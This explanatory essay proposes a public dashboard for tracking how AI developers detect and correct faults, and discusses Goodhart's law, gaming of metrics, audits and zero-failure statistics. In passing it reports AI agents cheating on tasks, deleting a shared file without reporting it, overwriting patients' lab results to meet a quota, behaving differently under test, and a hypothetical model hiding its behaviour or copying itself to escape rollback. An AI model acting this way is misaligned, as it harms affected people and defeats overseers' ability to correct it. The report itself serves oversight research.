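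A reading is easy to ignore if it doesn't require anyone to act. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and "clear decision authority". A trigger should therefore specify the reading that sets it off, the action required, the person responsible and the deadline. For example, if a rollback drill takes more than 24 hours, the head of deployment might have to repeat it within 30 days and delay the next release until a drill succeeds. The publisher of a public dashboard can't delay a release, but can promise to question the developer and publish the reply.

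Small numbers of events cause false alarms. With ten severe faults a year, an alarm might be set to go off when developers correct fewer than six in time. If the true rate of timely correction is 70%, chance alone will set it off in about 15% of years. Requiring two bad years in a row cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 2% in any two-year period. But if the true rate has fallen to 40%, the one-year rule has an 83% chance of detecting the fall in the first year, while the two-year rule has a 70% chance of detecting it after two years. It makes sense to attach a minor action, such as a letter, to the first bad reading and a major one to the second.

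### Three trackers that already exist

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. One language model discards irrelevant events, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could have. The models then classify each article separately, and the majority label can replace the event's original one.

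The OECD monitor would be a good daily source of candidates for the list of serious faults, though a person would have to check them because the OECD does not verify entries. It is less suitable for measuring how long corrections take. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. Anthropic restored Fable 5 about 19 days after shutting it off, so the monitor could easily record the shut-off and the return as unrelated events.

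Incident totals depend so much on the counting method that only changes within one source are informative, and those partly reflect how interested journalists are in AI. The OECD's description of its monitor gives about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and about 30 in another. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor was averaging 326 incidents a month by January 2026, while the AI Incident Database, which relies on human editors, recorded 362 in all of 2025.

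The second tracker is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security start-up Gray Swan. Gray Swan runs new models through 17 tests of its own, so the results don't depend on journalists or on developers' answers. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The most relevant test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

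The cheating rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, but small differences between models mean little. GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs, and since each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, a drop of 7.5 percentage points in one scenario would bring it level with Astra. A correctability dashboard could use the tracker as an outside measure of how much misbehaviour developers need to catch, but the tracker doesn't show whether they catch it. It has 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon, so comparisons should use only the tests that both models took.

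The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has a dashboard that ranks models separately on text, vision and risk. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the Risk Index is the average of six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. One test measures overconfidence on exam questions, and another measures strategic deception in text-based games. A model's deception score could therefore rise by 30 points without changing the index if its overconfidence score fell by 30. A correctability dashboard should use the individual test scores instead of the average.

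The Center's dashboard comes closest to measuring correction in its section on self-driving cars, which uses data on disengagements of Tesla's software, when the automated driving stops and the driver has to take over. An equivalent for AI agents could be the share of their actions that a monitor blocks. Globaia, whose website charts AI progress, cites Anthropic's figure that a live monitor blocked about one in 47,000 actions by Anthropic's internal agents in August 2026. A rise in that rate could mean either worse agents or a stricter monitor, so the dashboard would also need to show how often the monitor catches deliberately planted faults.

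### Putting forecasts beside measurements

A forecast is most useful next to the measurement it predicts, in the same unit and under the same definition. If developers corrected 60% of severe faults in time last year and forecasters expect 40% next year, a reader can see that forecasters expect a decline before the measurements show one. Globaia does this for AI progress by showing forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, after METR's measurements. It also gives ranges and lists what could make the forecasts wrong, such as their reliance on one evaluator's judgement of one company.

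The dashboard should give the date and number of forecasters for each forecast, and keep the forecast on record after the outcome is known so that readers can score it. Where two camps disagree, it should show each camp's median. On the METR question about models evading deactivation, a single combined figure might have matched almost nobody's view. Any combined score should leave out forecasts, because forecasters will look at the dashboard before they answer, and a score that included their answers would partly depend on its own earlier values.

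### Keeping a series comparable

A change in how an index is calculated can look like a change in what it measures. After the Human Development Index formula changed, NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) applied the old and new formulas to the same data. The new formula gave many sub-Saharan African countries substantially lower scores. AI indices have this problem more often. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* notes that a September 2026 revision of Artificial Analysis' capability index cut almost every score by about six points. The next version re-scored only the newest models, so Globaia switched to a different index to keep its chart going back to 2023.

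Parallel Forecast's *Guidelines* use software-style version numbers, such as 1.2.0, for definitions. Forecasters include the version in each question, and anyone who cites only "the latest" risks a change in meaning before the question resolves. For a dashboard, the first number should increase whenever a new definition would change how any past case is counted. For instance, counting training pauses as correction events would require version 2.0, because it would add two past events to the total even though nothing new had happened.

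When an indicator's definition changes, the publisher should recalculate the old figures under the new definition. If that's impossible, it should report figures under both definitions for a year. If the old definition gives 10 faults for 2027 and the new one gives 15, a later count of 18 under the new definition corresponds to about 12 under the old one, assuming the ratio holds.

Discovering a past event late changes the data but not the definition. For example, Stanford HAI reports that in July 2025, xAI temporarily suspended Grok's text responses after the chatbot had praised Hitler. This seems to meet the definition of a correction event, which raises the count for April 2025 to September 2026 from three to four. At the new rate, the chance of at least two events in 2027 is about 75%, up from 59%. The dashboard should show a new date for that figure but keep the same version number.

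### A specimen dashboard

The thresholds below are starting points, and the readings are those available in early December 2026.

| Row | Latest reading | Forecast beside it | Updated | Trigger and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe faults reported | Not yet compiled | Number in 2027 | Quarterly | Up by half: find out whether monitoring improved |
| Detect: days from a fault's start to the first record | About 3 (GPT-4o), up to 54 (Medicare breach) | Median in 2027 | Quarterly | Median above 30: ask developers for results on planted faults |
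| Decide: days from first record to first action | Under 1 (GPT-4o) | Median in 2027 | Quarterly | Median above 7: publish developers' explanations |
| Reverse: hours to complete a surprise rollback drill | Developers not yet asked | Chance that all major developers manage it within 24 hours | Twice a year | Over 24 hours or no answer: ask again within 30 days and publish the reply |
| Check: "stopped" faults that return within 180 days | Not yet compiled | Chance of any return in 2027 | Yearly | Any return: reopen the case and seek an outside test |
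| Correction events (version 1.0) | 4 in 18 months: 1 stopped, 1 incomplete, 1 disputed, 1 not yet coded | 75% chance of at least 2 in 2027, from the past rate alone | When one begins | Two incomplete in a row: open a forecasting question on the next |
| Cheating by AI agents in Gray Swan's test | 0.8% to 62.8%, depending on the model | Highest rate among the five most used models in late 2027 | Each major release | A widely used model above 10%: ask how its developer monitors it |
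| Open-weight lag | About a year (February 2026) | Chance of falling below 180 days in 2027 | Each new open-weight record | Below 180 days twice: warn that withdrawals gain little time |

The most worrying combination would be a rise in severe faults with no rise in correction events, particularly if monitoring hadn't become better at detecting planted faults.

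## How tracked measures get gamed, and what helps

The publisher of the specimen dashboard would question any developer whose rollback drill took more than 24 hours, and would publish the reply. A developer could avoid that embarrassment by getting better at rollbacks. It could also keep one easy rollback ready and use it for every drill, which takes less work and looks the same on the dashboard.

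Goodhart's law predicts that some developers will improve their scores on a tracked measure without improving what it is meant to measure. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase by Marilyn Strathern.

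The social scientist Donald Campbell had a similar idea at about the same time. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he added that using a number for decisions tends to corrupt the activity it measures as well as the number. For AI, the damage to the activity is more worrying. A misleading drill time fools some readers, but a developer that moves engineers from watching for real faults to practising drills will correct real faults more slowly.

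### Four ways a measure fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together. Regressional Goodhart comes from selecting on a noisy measure, and nobody has to cheat. Suppose a ministry gives a contract to the developer with the best score on a rollback drill. Each score is the developer's true quality plus luck, such as which engineers were on shift. If quality and luck vary equally and independently, quality accounts for half the variance in the scores, so on average half of any lead is real:

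expected quality above average = 2 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1.

If a drill score is the sum of quality and luck, each with a variance of 1, a score 2 points above average implies quality about 1 point above average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this problem, regressional Goodhart, the easiest type to beat, because Bayes' theorem gives the right discount. Averaging four drills also helps because it cuts the variance from luck to a quarter. A four-drill score 2 points above average then implies quality 2 × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 1.6 points above average.

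The discount is this simple only if quality and luck both follow bell curves. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage from pushing a measure further depends on how common very large errors are. If a faulty timer sometimes records a six-hour rollback as six seconds, the best scores will mostly be timer faults, and the top scorer may be no better than a developer picked at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when pushing a measure further is useless, and strong when it does harm.

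Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes a measure beyond the range in which it worked. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds above its design range. An AI developer might compare several versions of a model and release the one that triggers the fewest monitor alerts. A drop from 50 alerts per thousand tasks to ten probably means better behaviour, but a version with no alerts may instead produce output that misleads the monitor.

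Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. Developers with detailed rollback plans may well recover faster, because the careful engineers who write such plans also keep old versions ready to run. If a regulator then requires every developer to have a plan, the others can quickly copy one, and having a plan will no longer predict much about how fast a developer recovers.

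Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose goals differ from the measurer's. Suppose a developer fixes three severe faults in 240, 300 and 400 hours, a median of 300. It then makes seven trivial rollbacks, such as undoing a change to how its chatbot formats tables, that take 2 hours each. The median of all ten is 2 hours, although the developer fixed no severe fault any faster. Reporting severe faults separately brings the median back to 300 hours. But if the developer then reclassifies the 400-hour fault as minor, the median for severe faults falls to 270 hours.

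Rewards can make gaming worse. According to a story that may be a legend, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. A regulator who paid developers for every fault they found and fixed might likewise get models with more faults that are easy to find and fix.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

Each year from 2001, the government in England rated every hospital trust, an organisation that runs public hospitals, from zero to three stars. The rating depended on about 50 targets and indicators, and a few key ones, mostly about waiting times, counted more than the rest. In the first year, 12 trusts got no stars, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

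*What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compared official results with patient surveys and auditors' findings. The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. In 2004–05, hospitals reported meeting the four-hour limit for 96% of patients, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had been there for four hours or less. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so waits probably did get shorter, even if hospitals overstated how short they were.

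Auditors made spot checks at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19, including deliberate misreporting at three. Other hospitals reported accurate figures but got them in ways nobody had intended. Some made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours of arrival. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by delaying and cancelling follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

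Targets can also discourage people from doing much better than they have to. Bevan and Hood quote a saying that a wise Soviet factory director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent", because planners based next year's target on this year's output. Similarly, a developer that could finish a drill in two hours might take 20 hours if it feared that the dashboard's publisher would lower the 24-hour limit.

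### Evidence that public pressure works

These problems don't show that the targets did more harm than good. Bevan (2009), in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, argued that they hadn't, and that they had improved care. The best evidence comes from ambulance services. All four UK countries adopted the same target of reaching 75% of possibly life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but only England included it in a public rating. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, found that only England met it. Three English services hit the target in 2000–01, before the ratings covered ambulances, and 26 of 31 did four years later. The other three countries each reached fewer than 60% of these calls in time.

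Here too, some staff cheated. In about a third of the English services, they "corrected" response times, which in some places left a suspicious spike at eight minutes. But an official investigation estimated that the corrections had improved a service's result by at most 6%, compared with gains of up to 20% since 1999. That estimate covers only altered times, but services also decided for themselves which calls were life-threatening, and the share they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

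An experiment in Wisconsin found a similar effect without any threat to managers' jobs. Judith Hibbard and her colleagues published a ranking of 24 hospitals by quality of care and publicised it widely. Managers at a second group of hospitals got their results privately, and a third group got no report. The publicly ranked hospitals made significantly greater efforts to improve than either of the other groups. They did this to protect their reputations, since patients didn't leave the badly ranked hospitals. The weaker response to the private reports suggests that information alone wasn't enough.

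Hibbard's work suggests that a measure changes behavior if it ranks people, reaches a wide audience, is easy to understand and is published again later. A dashboard with eight rows and no headline score fits these conditions poorly. A reasonable compromise is to name the best and worst developers at each step of a correction, as long as the difference between them is larger than the likely measurement error.

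Shame might not work as well on AI companies as it did on English ambulance services. The ambulance managers feared for their jobs, and Bevan and Hamblin say more research is needed to separate the effect of that fear from the effect on reputations. An ambulance service also doesn't lose customers to a rival by being careful, as an AI company might. Still, Bevan and Hamblin make a good point that people are unlikely to take a measure seriously if they have no incentive to game it, and they conclude that its designers should plan for gaming from the start.

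### Publishing only the best score

AI developers already compete over at least one public measure. On the website Chatbot Arena, people ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested many unreleased versions at once and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

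To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model without telling the site they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Eight of the study's 13 authors worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies that benefited, but the experiment is simple enough that this conflict of interest matters little.

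*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, points out that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. That is why publishing only the best score is misleading. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. If a developer submitted 27 identical copies with independent errors of that size and published only the highest score, it would be more than 20 points too high on average.

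The size of the advantage from testing many versions is disputed. Singh and colleagues' simulation doesn't settle it, because they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. New votes do remove the advantage, because a lucky version is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 votes from after its release. Singh and colleagues wanted a stricter rule barring developers from withdrawing any score.

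The model version tested on a leaderboard may also differ from the one released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from the leaderboard's operators that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". A company could do something similar in a rollback drill by testing a small, simple model and letting readers assume that the result applies to its main product.

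A developer could choose the best of several drills in the same way. Suppose its rollbacks take 20 hours on average, with a standard deviation of six hours. If it runs ten drills privately and publishes the fastest, the published time will average about 11 hours. That figure would be true but a poor guide to how long a rollback would take in an emergency. The dashboard's publisher should therefore count only drills that the developer registers before they start, and print every result.

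### How a record of corrections could be distorted

The hospital and leaderboard cases suggest four distortions to watch for in a record of AI corrections.

| Distortion | What the developer does | What improves | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Calls a severe fault minor, or a withdrawal a planned retirement | Share of severe faults corrected in time | An outsider who classifies each fault from the first reports |
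| Unannounced fixes | Repairs a model without mentioning it | Number of faults | Weekly tests of the public model that show unexplained changes |
| Staged drills | Prepares an easy rollback in advance | Drill time | Real rollbacks that take much longer |
| Fewer disclosures | Stops reporting faults that outsiders are unlikely to find | Number of faults and share corrected | Faults that victims, journalists or staff report first |

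Unannounced fixes do the least harm, because users still get a better model, though other developers can't learn from the fault. Fewer disclosures would be the most damaging. Suppose a developer has ten severe faults and corrects five in time, a rate of 50%. If it doesn't disclose three of the uncorrected faults, its rate rises to five out of seven, or 71%, and its model looks safer. A developer that reports all ten looks worse on both counts. Bevan and Hood warn that honest organisations in this position learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and start to game the measure too.

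Answers to a safety index's survey are even easier to polish because the developer writes them. Some staff may have private reasons to distort the record, such as a bet on a forecasting question about it. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

### Why four developers weakened their pause pledges

By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their AI approached certain danger levels, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But all of them would want well-resourced rivals in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify. They haven't defined what would start such a pause,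 what would end it or who would decide.

The Future of Life Institute's safety index tracked these pledges, but competition explains the retreat from them more easily than the tracking does. A promise to stop alone is a bigger disadvantage when rivals are close behind. If developers had been gaming the index, they would probably have kept the pledges in print and ignored them when the time came. Instead, they gave up wording that the index's expert reviewers liked.

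The change did not lower grades in the index much either. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C. Anthropic stayed at C+, Google DeepMind stayed at C, and Meta rose from D to D+. The grades cover 37 indicators, so progress on other indicators may have offset the weaker pledges. But a developer that cared only about its grade had little reason to keep its pledge.

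Some of the companies gave competitors' behaviour as a reason or made their new commitments depend on it. This is weak evidence that competitors were the real reason, because blaming rivals sounds better than admitting that you want to release a product. Suppose a company had a 90% chance of mentioning competitors if they were the real reason and a 60% chance if they weren't. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that competitors were the real reason should raise that to 60%.

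Tracking may have contributed in another way. A precise promise becomes riskier once regulators, courts and reviewers start to hold a company to its wording, so the company's lawyers may prefer a vaguer one. This explanation also fits the timing, since the developers were revising their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and the EU. One could test it by comparing public promises with ones that nobody rates, such as those in private contracts with customers, but outsiders can't see those contracts. Competition should weaken both kinds of promise, while tracking should weaken mainly the public ones. Competition explains the available evidence better, but tracking may have had a smaller effect.

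Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute that publishes the index, says in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". He notes that more than half of the companies now answer it, and five out of nine did this time. But answering a survey takes a company very little effort, and all four companies that weakened their pledges answered it. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, which is a reason to rely more on the companies' documents than on the reviewers' descriptions of them.

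Pledges may not be a very good guide to conduct. OpenAI had weakened its pledge, yet it paused some of its training twice in 2026. Both pauses followed incidents, whereas the original pledges were about stopping before anything went wrong. A dashboard should therefore record pledges and actual pauses separately.

### Remedies and their costs

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) recommends that designers, before adopting a measure, imagine how people would game it. This is the easiest remedy to apply. A dashboard's publisher could give a few engineers an afternoon to find the simplest way to get a perfect score. But if the publisher then writes a rule against every trick, developers may have no freedom to find better ways of correcting faults.

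Pairing measures makes some tricks less useful. Bevan and Hamblin suggest tracking ambulance response times together with how often patients in cardiac arrest regain a pulse. If ambulances get faster but no more patients regain a pulse, someone should find out why. The dashboard for AI could pair the time taken to withdraw a model with the share of faults that come back. Pairs require more data and are harder to turn into a ranking that the public will understand. Pairing also fails if the same trick improves both numbers, as when a developer hides a fault and so improves its record on speed and recurrence. Outsiders should therefore supply at least one of the two measures.

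Audits can catch false reports. Nobody systematically audited the data behind England's star ratings, and Bevan and Hood suspect that the government preferred not to look because it wanted good results too. An auditor of AI corrections should therefore answer to someone who doesn't benefit from good numbers. There are so few correction events that an auditor could check every one. If the auditor checked only a random fifth, a developer that misreported three events would have a 51% chance of avoiding detection.

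The main drawback of audits is that the auditor needs access to internal logs that contain trade secrets and customers' data. One audit is also not enough. Investigators named Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders for altering response times, but up to three years later its staff were still doing it. They changed the times of nearly 600 of the most urgent calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

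Unannounced tests make staging harder. The dashboard's publisher could list ten rollback scenarios and draw three at random on the day of the test. A developer that had prepared for only three of them would have a 1 in 120 chance of getting exactly those. Everyone would know the list and the method of drawing, but developers wouldn't know in advance which scenarios they would face. However, a surprise rollback can interrupt a service that people rely on, such as a hospital's records system. Testers could limit the harm by using a copy of the system or a small share of its users, though a limited drill is also easier than a real emergency. Inspectors who visit in person also often learn things from staff. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes which found that inspectors rarely leave without a useful tip-off from an employee.

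Some indicators may need to stay secret until after the measurement. The English doctor Harold Shipman murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical check of death rates, applied to the historical data, would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood think that if Shipman had known the threshold, he would have kept the number of murders below it. An AI developer that knows which fault triggers an alarm could similarly avoid that fault and neglect the rest.

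Developers may think it unfair to be judged by rules they haven't seen, and Manheim warns that secret rules tend to leak as people work out what earns a reward. Changing the indicators every year makes them harder to game but makes it impossible to follow a trend. A sensible design would keep the dashboard's eight rows fixed and public, and add two or three undisclosed tests that change each year. The publisher could reveal those tests along with the results, so that developers could check whether they were fair.

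These methods do little against a fault that a developer has successfully hidden, so protecting people who disclose such faults is probably the most valuable remedy. In 2006 whistle-blowers at one English ambulance service contacted the health service's fraud investigators, and the audit that followed found that six of 31 services had failed to record response times accurately. The Future of Life Institute rates Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable on paper, but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. It urges Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to publish a whistleblowing policy. Protection brings some false accusations, and a public report might reveal a weakness that criminals could use. A confidential channel to a regulator would reduce both problems if the regulator investigates the reports.

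Companies also need a reason to disclose faults. If outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering a hidden fault, the penalty for hiding it must be more than five times the cost of reporting it for hiding to be more expensive on average. A regulator can raise the penalty or make honest reporting cheaper, for instance by promising not to fine a developer for late detection if it reports the fault within a week of finding it. Because this promise would let some careless developers off lightly, it should not stop people harmed by the fault from claiming compensation.

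## What a record of successful corrections can and cannot show

Suppose a complete and honest list for 2027 to 2029 contains 20 serious faults in deployed models, and developers corrected all of them. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could easily be higher. If every correction had a 5% chance of failing, developers would still have a 36% chance of correcting all 20.

To see how high the rate could plausibly be, find the one that would make such a run unlikely. If each correction fails with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of 20 successes is (1 − *r*)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

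*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 14%. The rule of three, a shortcut that puts the bound at 3/*n* after *n* successes, gives 15%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that nobody had died in their keyhole operations. None of the published series it checked included a major blood vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the study.

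Lowering the bound to 1% requires 299 successes in a row. At four known correction events every 18 months, reaching 299 would take more than a century.

The bound is also too pessimistic to serve as an estimate of the failure rate, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. If all 20 corrections succeeded at each of four steps (detecting, deciding, reversing and checking), the bound on each step's failure rate is 14%. Treating those bounds as estimates would imply that 45% of corrections fail at some step, although the same 20 cases put the bound for the whole process at 14%.

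*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* advises people to be more "candid than conservative" by stating their prior beliefs and updating them. Someone who began by thinking all failure rates equally likely would now expect about 4.5% of corrections to fail. A pessimist whose prior belief was equivalent to seeing five failures in ten attempts would still expect 17%. Publishing both figures is more informative than publishing the bound alone.

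### Twenty cases may be worth fewer than twenty

If one company made all 20 corrections with the same rollback tool, they are closer to one success repeated 20 times than to 20 independent successes. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that assuming independence can lead to very optimistic confidence as successes accumulate. If the 20 corrections carried only as much information as five independent ones, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 45%.

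*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) shows how to handle this. It gave AI agents targets that created an incentive to break rules. In one scenario, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 were eligible. One model overwrote the laboratory results of 25 others so that they would qualify. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs. Because those runs were two versions each of 40 scenarios, Li and colleagues counted 40 cases and reported an upper bound of 8.81% on its violation rate. They used a two-sided interval, which gives a slightly higher bound than the formula above. Treating all 80 runs as independent would have roughly halved the bound. They also state that the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave in real deployments.

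### When the next model is different

The 14% bound applies only if the next fault is of the same kind as the last 20. Engineers who test driverless cars have a similar problem whenever driving conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven through a city's winter without a failure and will now drive there in summer. In the paper's example, adverse conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace only about 120 summer ones.

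At that ratio, 20 corrections of old models would count as much as between two and three corrections of a new one. The ratio depends on the example's assumptions, and it may give old corrections too much weight for AI, because the car's software stayed the same while AI models change. Using it also requires confidence that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones, which pessimists deny for more capable models.

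Newer models have not been reliably safer. Li and colleagues ran the same 40 scenarios on earlier models from nine product families. The newer model misbehaved less often in five families and more often in four. The two clearest changes were increases, from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 40.0% to 62.8% between two versions of Grok. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, so a family may also improve again. None of these tests measured whether people could correct the misbehaviour, but they are a reason not to assume that the next model will behave like the current one.

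There is a good argument that people can extend a safety record step by step. Regulators might certify a new type of aircraft after about 1,000 test flights, though it may go on to make tens of millions of flights, as the Airbus A320 series has. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months, when few of the aircraft are flying. Those months then provide evidence about the next six, when the fleet is larger. An AI developer could similarly release a model to a thousand users, then to a million.

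This works for aircraft because later aircraft closely resemble the first, and because people can investigate a crash and fix the rest of the fleet. A staged release can test one model in this way, but the next generation is a different model. Small risks also add up over generations. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, notes that a bound on risk for one round is not a guarantee for the robot's lifetime. If each of ten generations has at most a 2% chance of a grave failure, the chance of at least one such failure could be as high as 20%.

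### Do small corrections show that institutions work?

Optimists can argue that a company would correct a grave fault with much the same resources it uses to correct a small one: staff who watch for trouble, managers with the authority to withdraw a model, and an old version ready to run. Each correction gives the company practice, and people may try harder when more is at stake. OpenAI took about five days to remove a model that flattered users, but it would probably move faster if the model were attacking a power grid.

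The pessimistic reading is that people corrected those faults because they were easy to correct. The models did not hide what they were doing or resist being replaced, and the damage grew slowly enough for people to react. On this view, 20 successes show only that small faults can be corrected.

The two sides could make some progress by asking what made each correction succeed and whether the same conditions would hold in a more serious case. In April 2025, users complained about GPT-4o's flattery, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. Users would not complain about a dangerous model that behaved well whenever people were watching. OpenAI would still have an earlier version to restore, but restoring it would not help if the dangerous model had already copied itself to someone else's computers.

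### Sorting the results

Sorting corrections by severity and by the model's capability makes the dispute partly testable. Whoever sorts them has to use the first reports to rate severity by the damage a fault could have done, because the actual damage depends on the correction. Suppose developers fix seven of ten identical faults within a day, after $1 million of damage each, while the other three run for months and do $50 million each. Sorting by actual damage would make it look as if developers fix every small fault within a day and no large ones, although all ten faults were the same.

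The numbers in this table are invented. A "critical" fault is one that could prevent any further correction.

| Severity | Corrected in less capable models | Corrected in more capable models | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 78 of 80 | 58 of 60 | 97% |
| Moderate | 27 of 30 | 22 of 25 | 89% |
| Severe | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 70% |
| Critical | No cases | No cases | Unknown |
| All | 113 of 120 | 86 of 95 | 93% |

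The overall success rate of 93% mostly reflects minor faults. The fall from 97% for minor faults to 70% for grave ones is unlikely to be due to chance, and it would count against the view that institutions handle both equally well. The difference between 8 of 10 and 6 of 10 could easily be chance, so this record wouldn't settle whether more capable models are harder to correct.

The record also can't show what would happen to critical faults. The failure rate roughly triples from one class to the next, and tripling it again would give 90%. But the odds of failure roughly quadruple each time, and quadrupling them again would give a failure rate of 63%. Both patterns fit the first three rows reasonably well. People can sometimes extrapolate far beyond their tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to use small tests to forecast risks for a full deployment, which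 could involve billions of queries. However, that method depends on future queries resembling past ones, and a critical fault may differ in kind from a severe one.

If success stayed at 97% in every row, that would only weakly support the optimists' view. Yudkowsky also expects weak systems to be correctable, so steady success with them has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A column for faults in which the model concealed its behaviour or resisted correction would be more informative, because a few dozen of those cases would provide more evidence than hundreds of corrected chatbots.

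### Failures that leave no record

A list of corrections could be biased towards success even if everyone reported honestly, because a severe enough failure might leave nobody to record it. If 100 worlds each had 20 critical faults, and each fault had a 5% chance of ending its world, about 36 worlds would survive, and people in all 36 would see a perfect record of corrections.

Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, point out that people would find themselves on a planet that had survived even if cosmic catastrophes were very common. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that estimates based on past frequencies therefore systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that destroy all observers. ("Anthropic" here means relating to observers and has nothing to do with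 the company.)

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disagrees. He accepts that, given that we survived, the true rate of potentially fatal events is probably higher than the observed rate. But long survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and he argues that the two effects cancel out. He compares two people who study whether a diet helps people live to 100. One picks people who have already reached 100, so their long lives are not evidence about the diet. The other picks people at random when they are young, and if they all reach 100, that is good evidence for the diet.

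The imaginary worlds support Thomas's argument. If we add 100 safe worlds, in which critical faults are never fatal, all 100 survive. That makes 136 surviving worlds, of which 36 were risky. Someone who initially gave their world a 50% chance of being risky should lower this to about 26% after surviving 20 critical faults.

People tracking AI also resemble the second researcher, because they were alive before the faults began and can record forecasts in advance. Surviving critical faults would therefore be evidence, but surviving 20 minor ones wouldn't, since nobody was at risk of dying from them.

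Ordinary selection effects are probably a bigger problem for now. A start-up that collapses after a failed correction may never publish an account of it, and a fault that nobody notices never gets listed. These gaps resemble the first researcher's choice of centenarians, and outsiders can reduce them by searching for missing cases.

### Near misses over the Potomac

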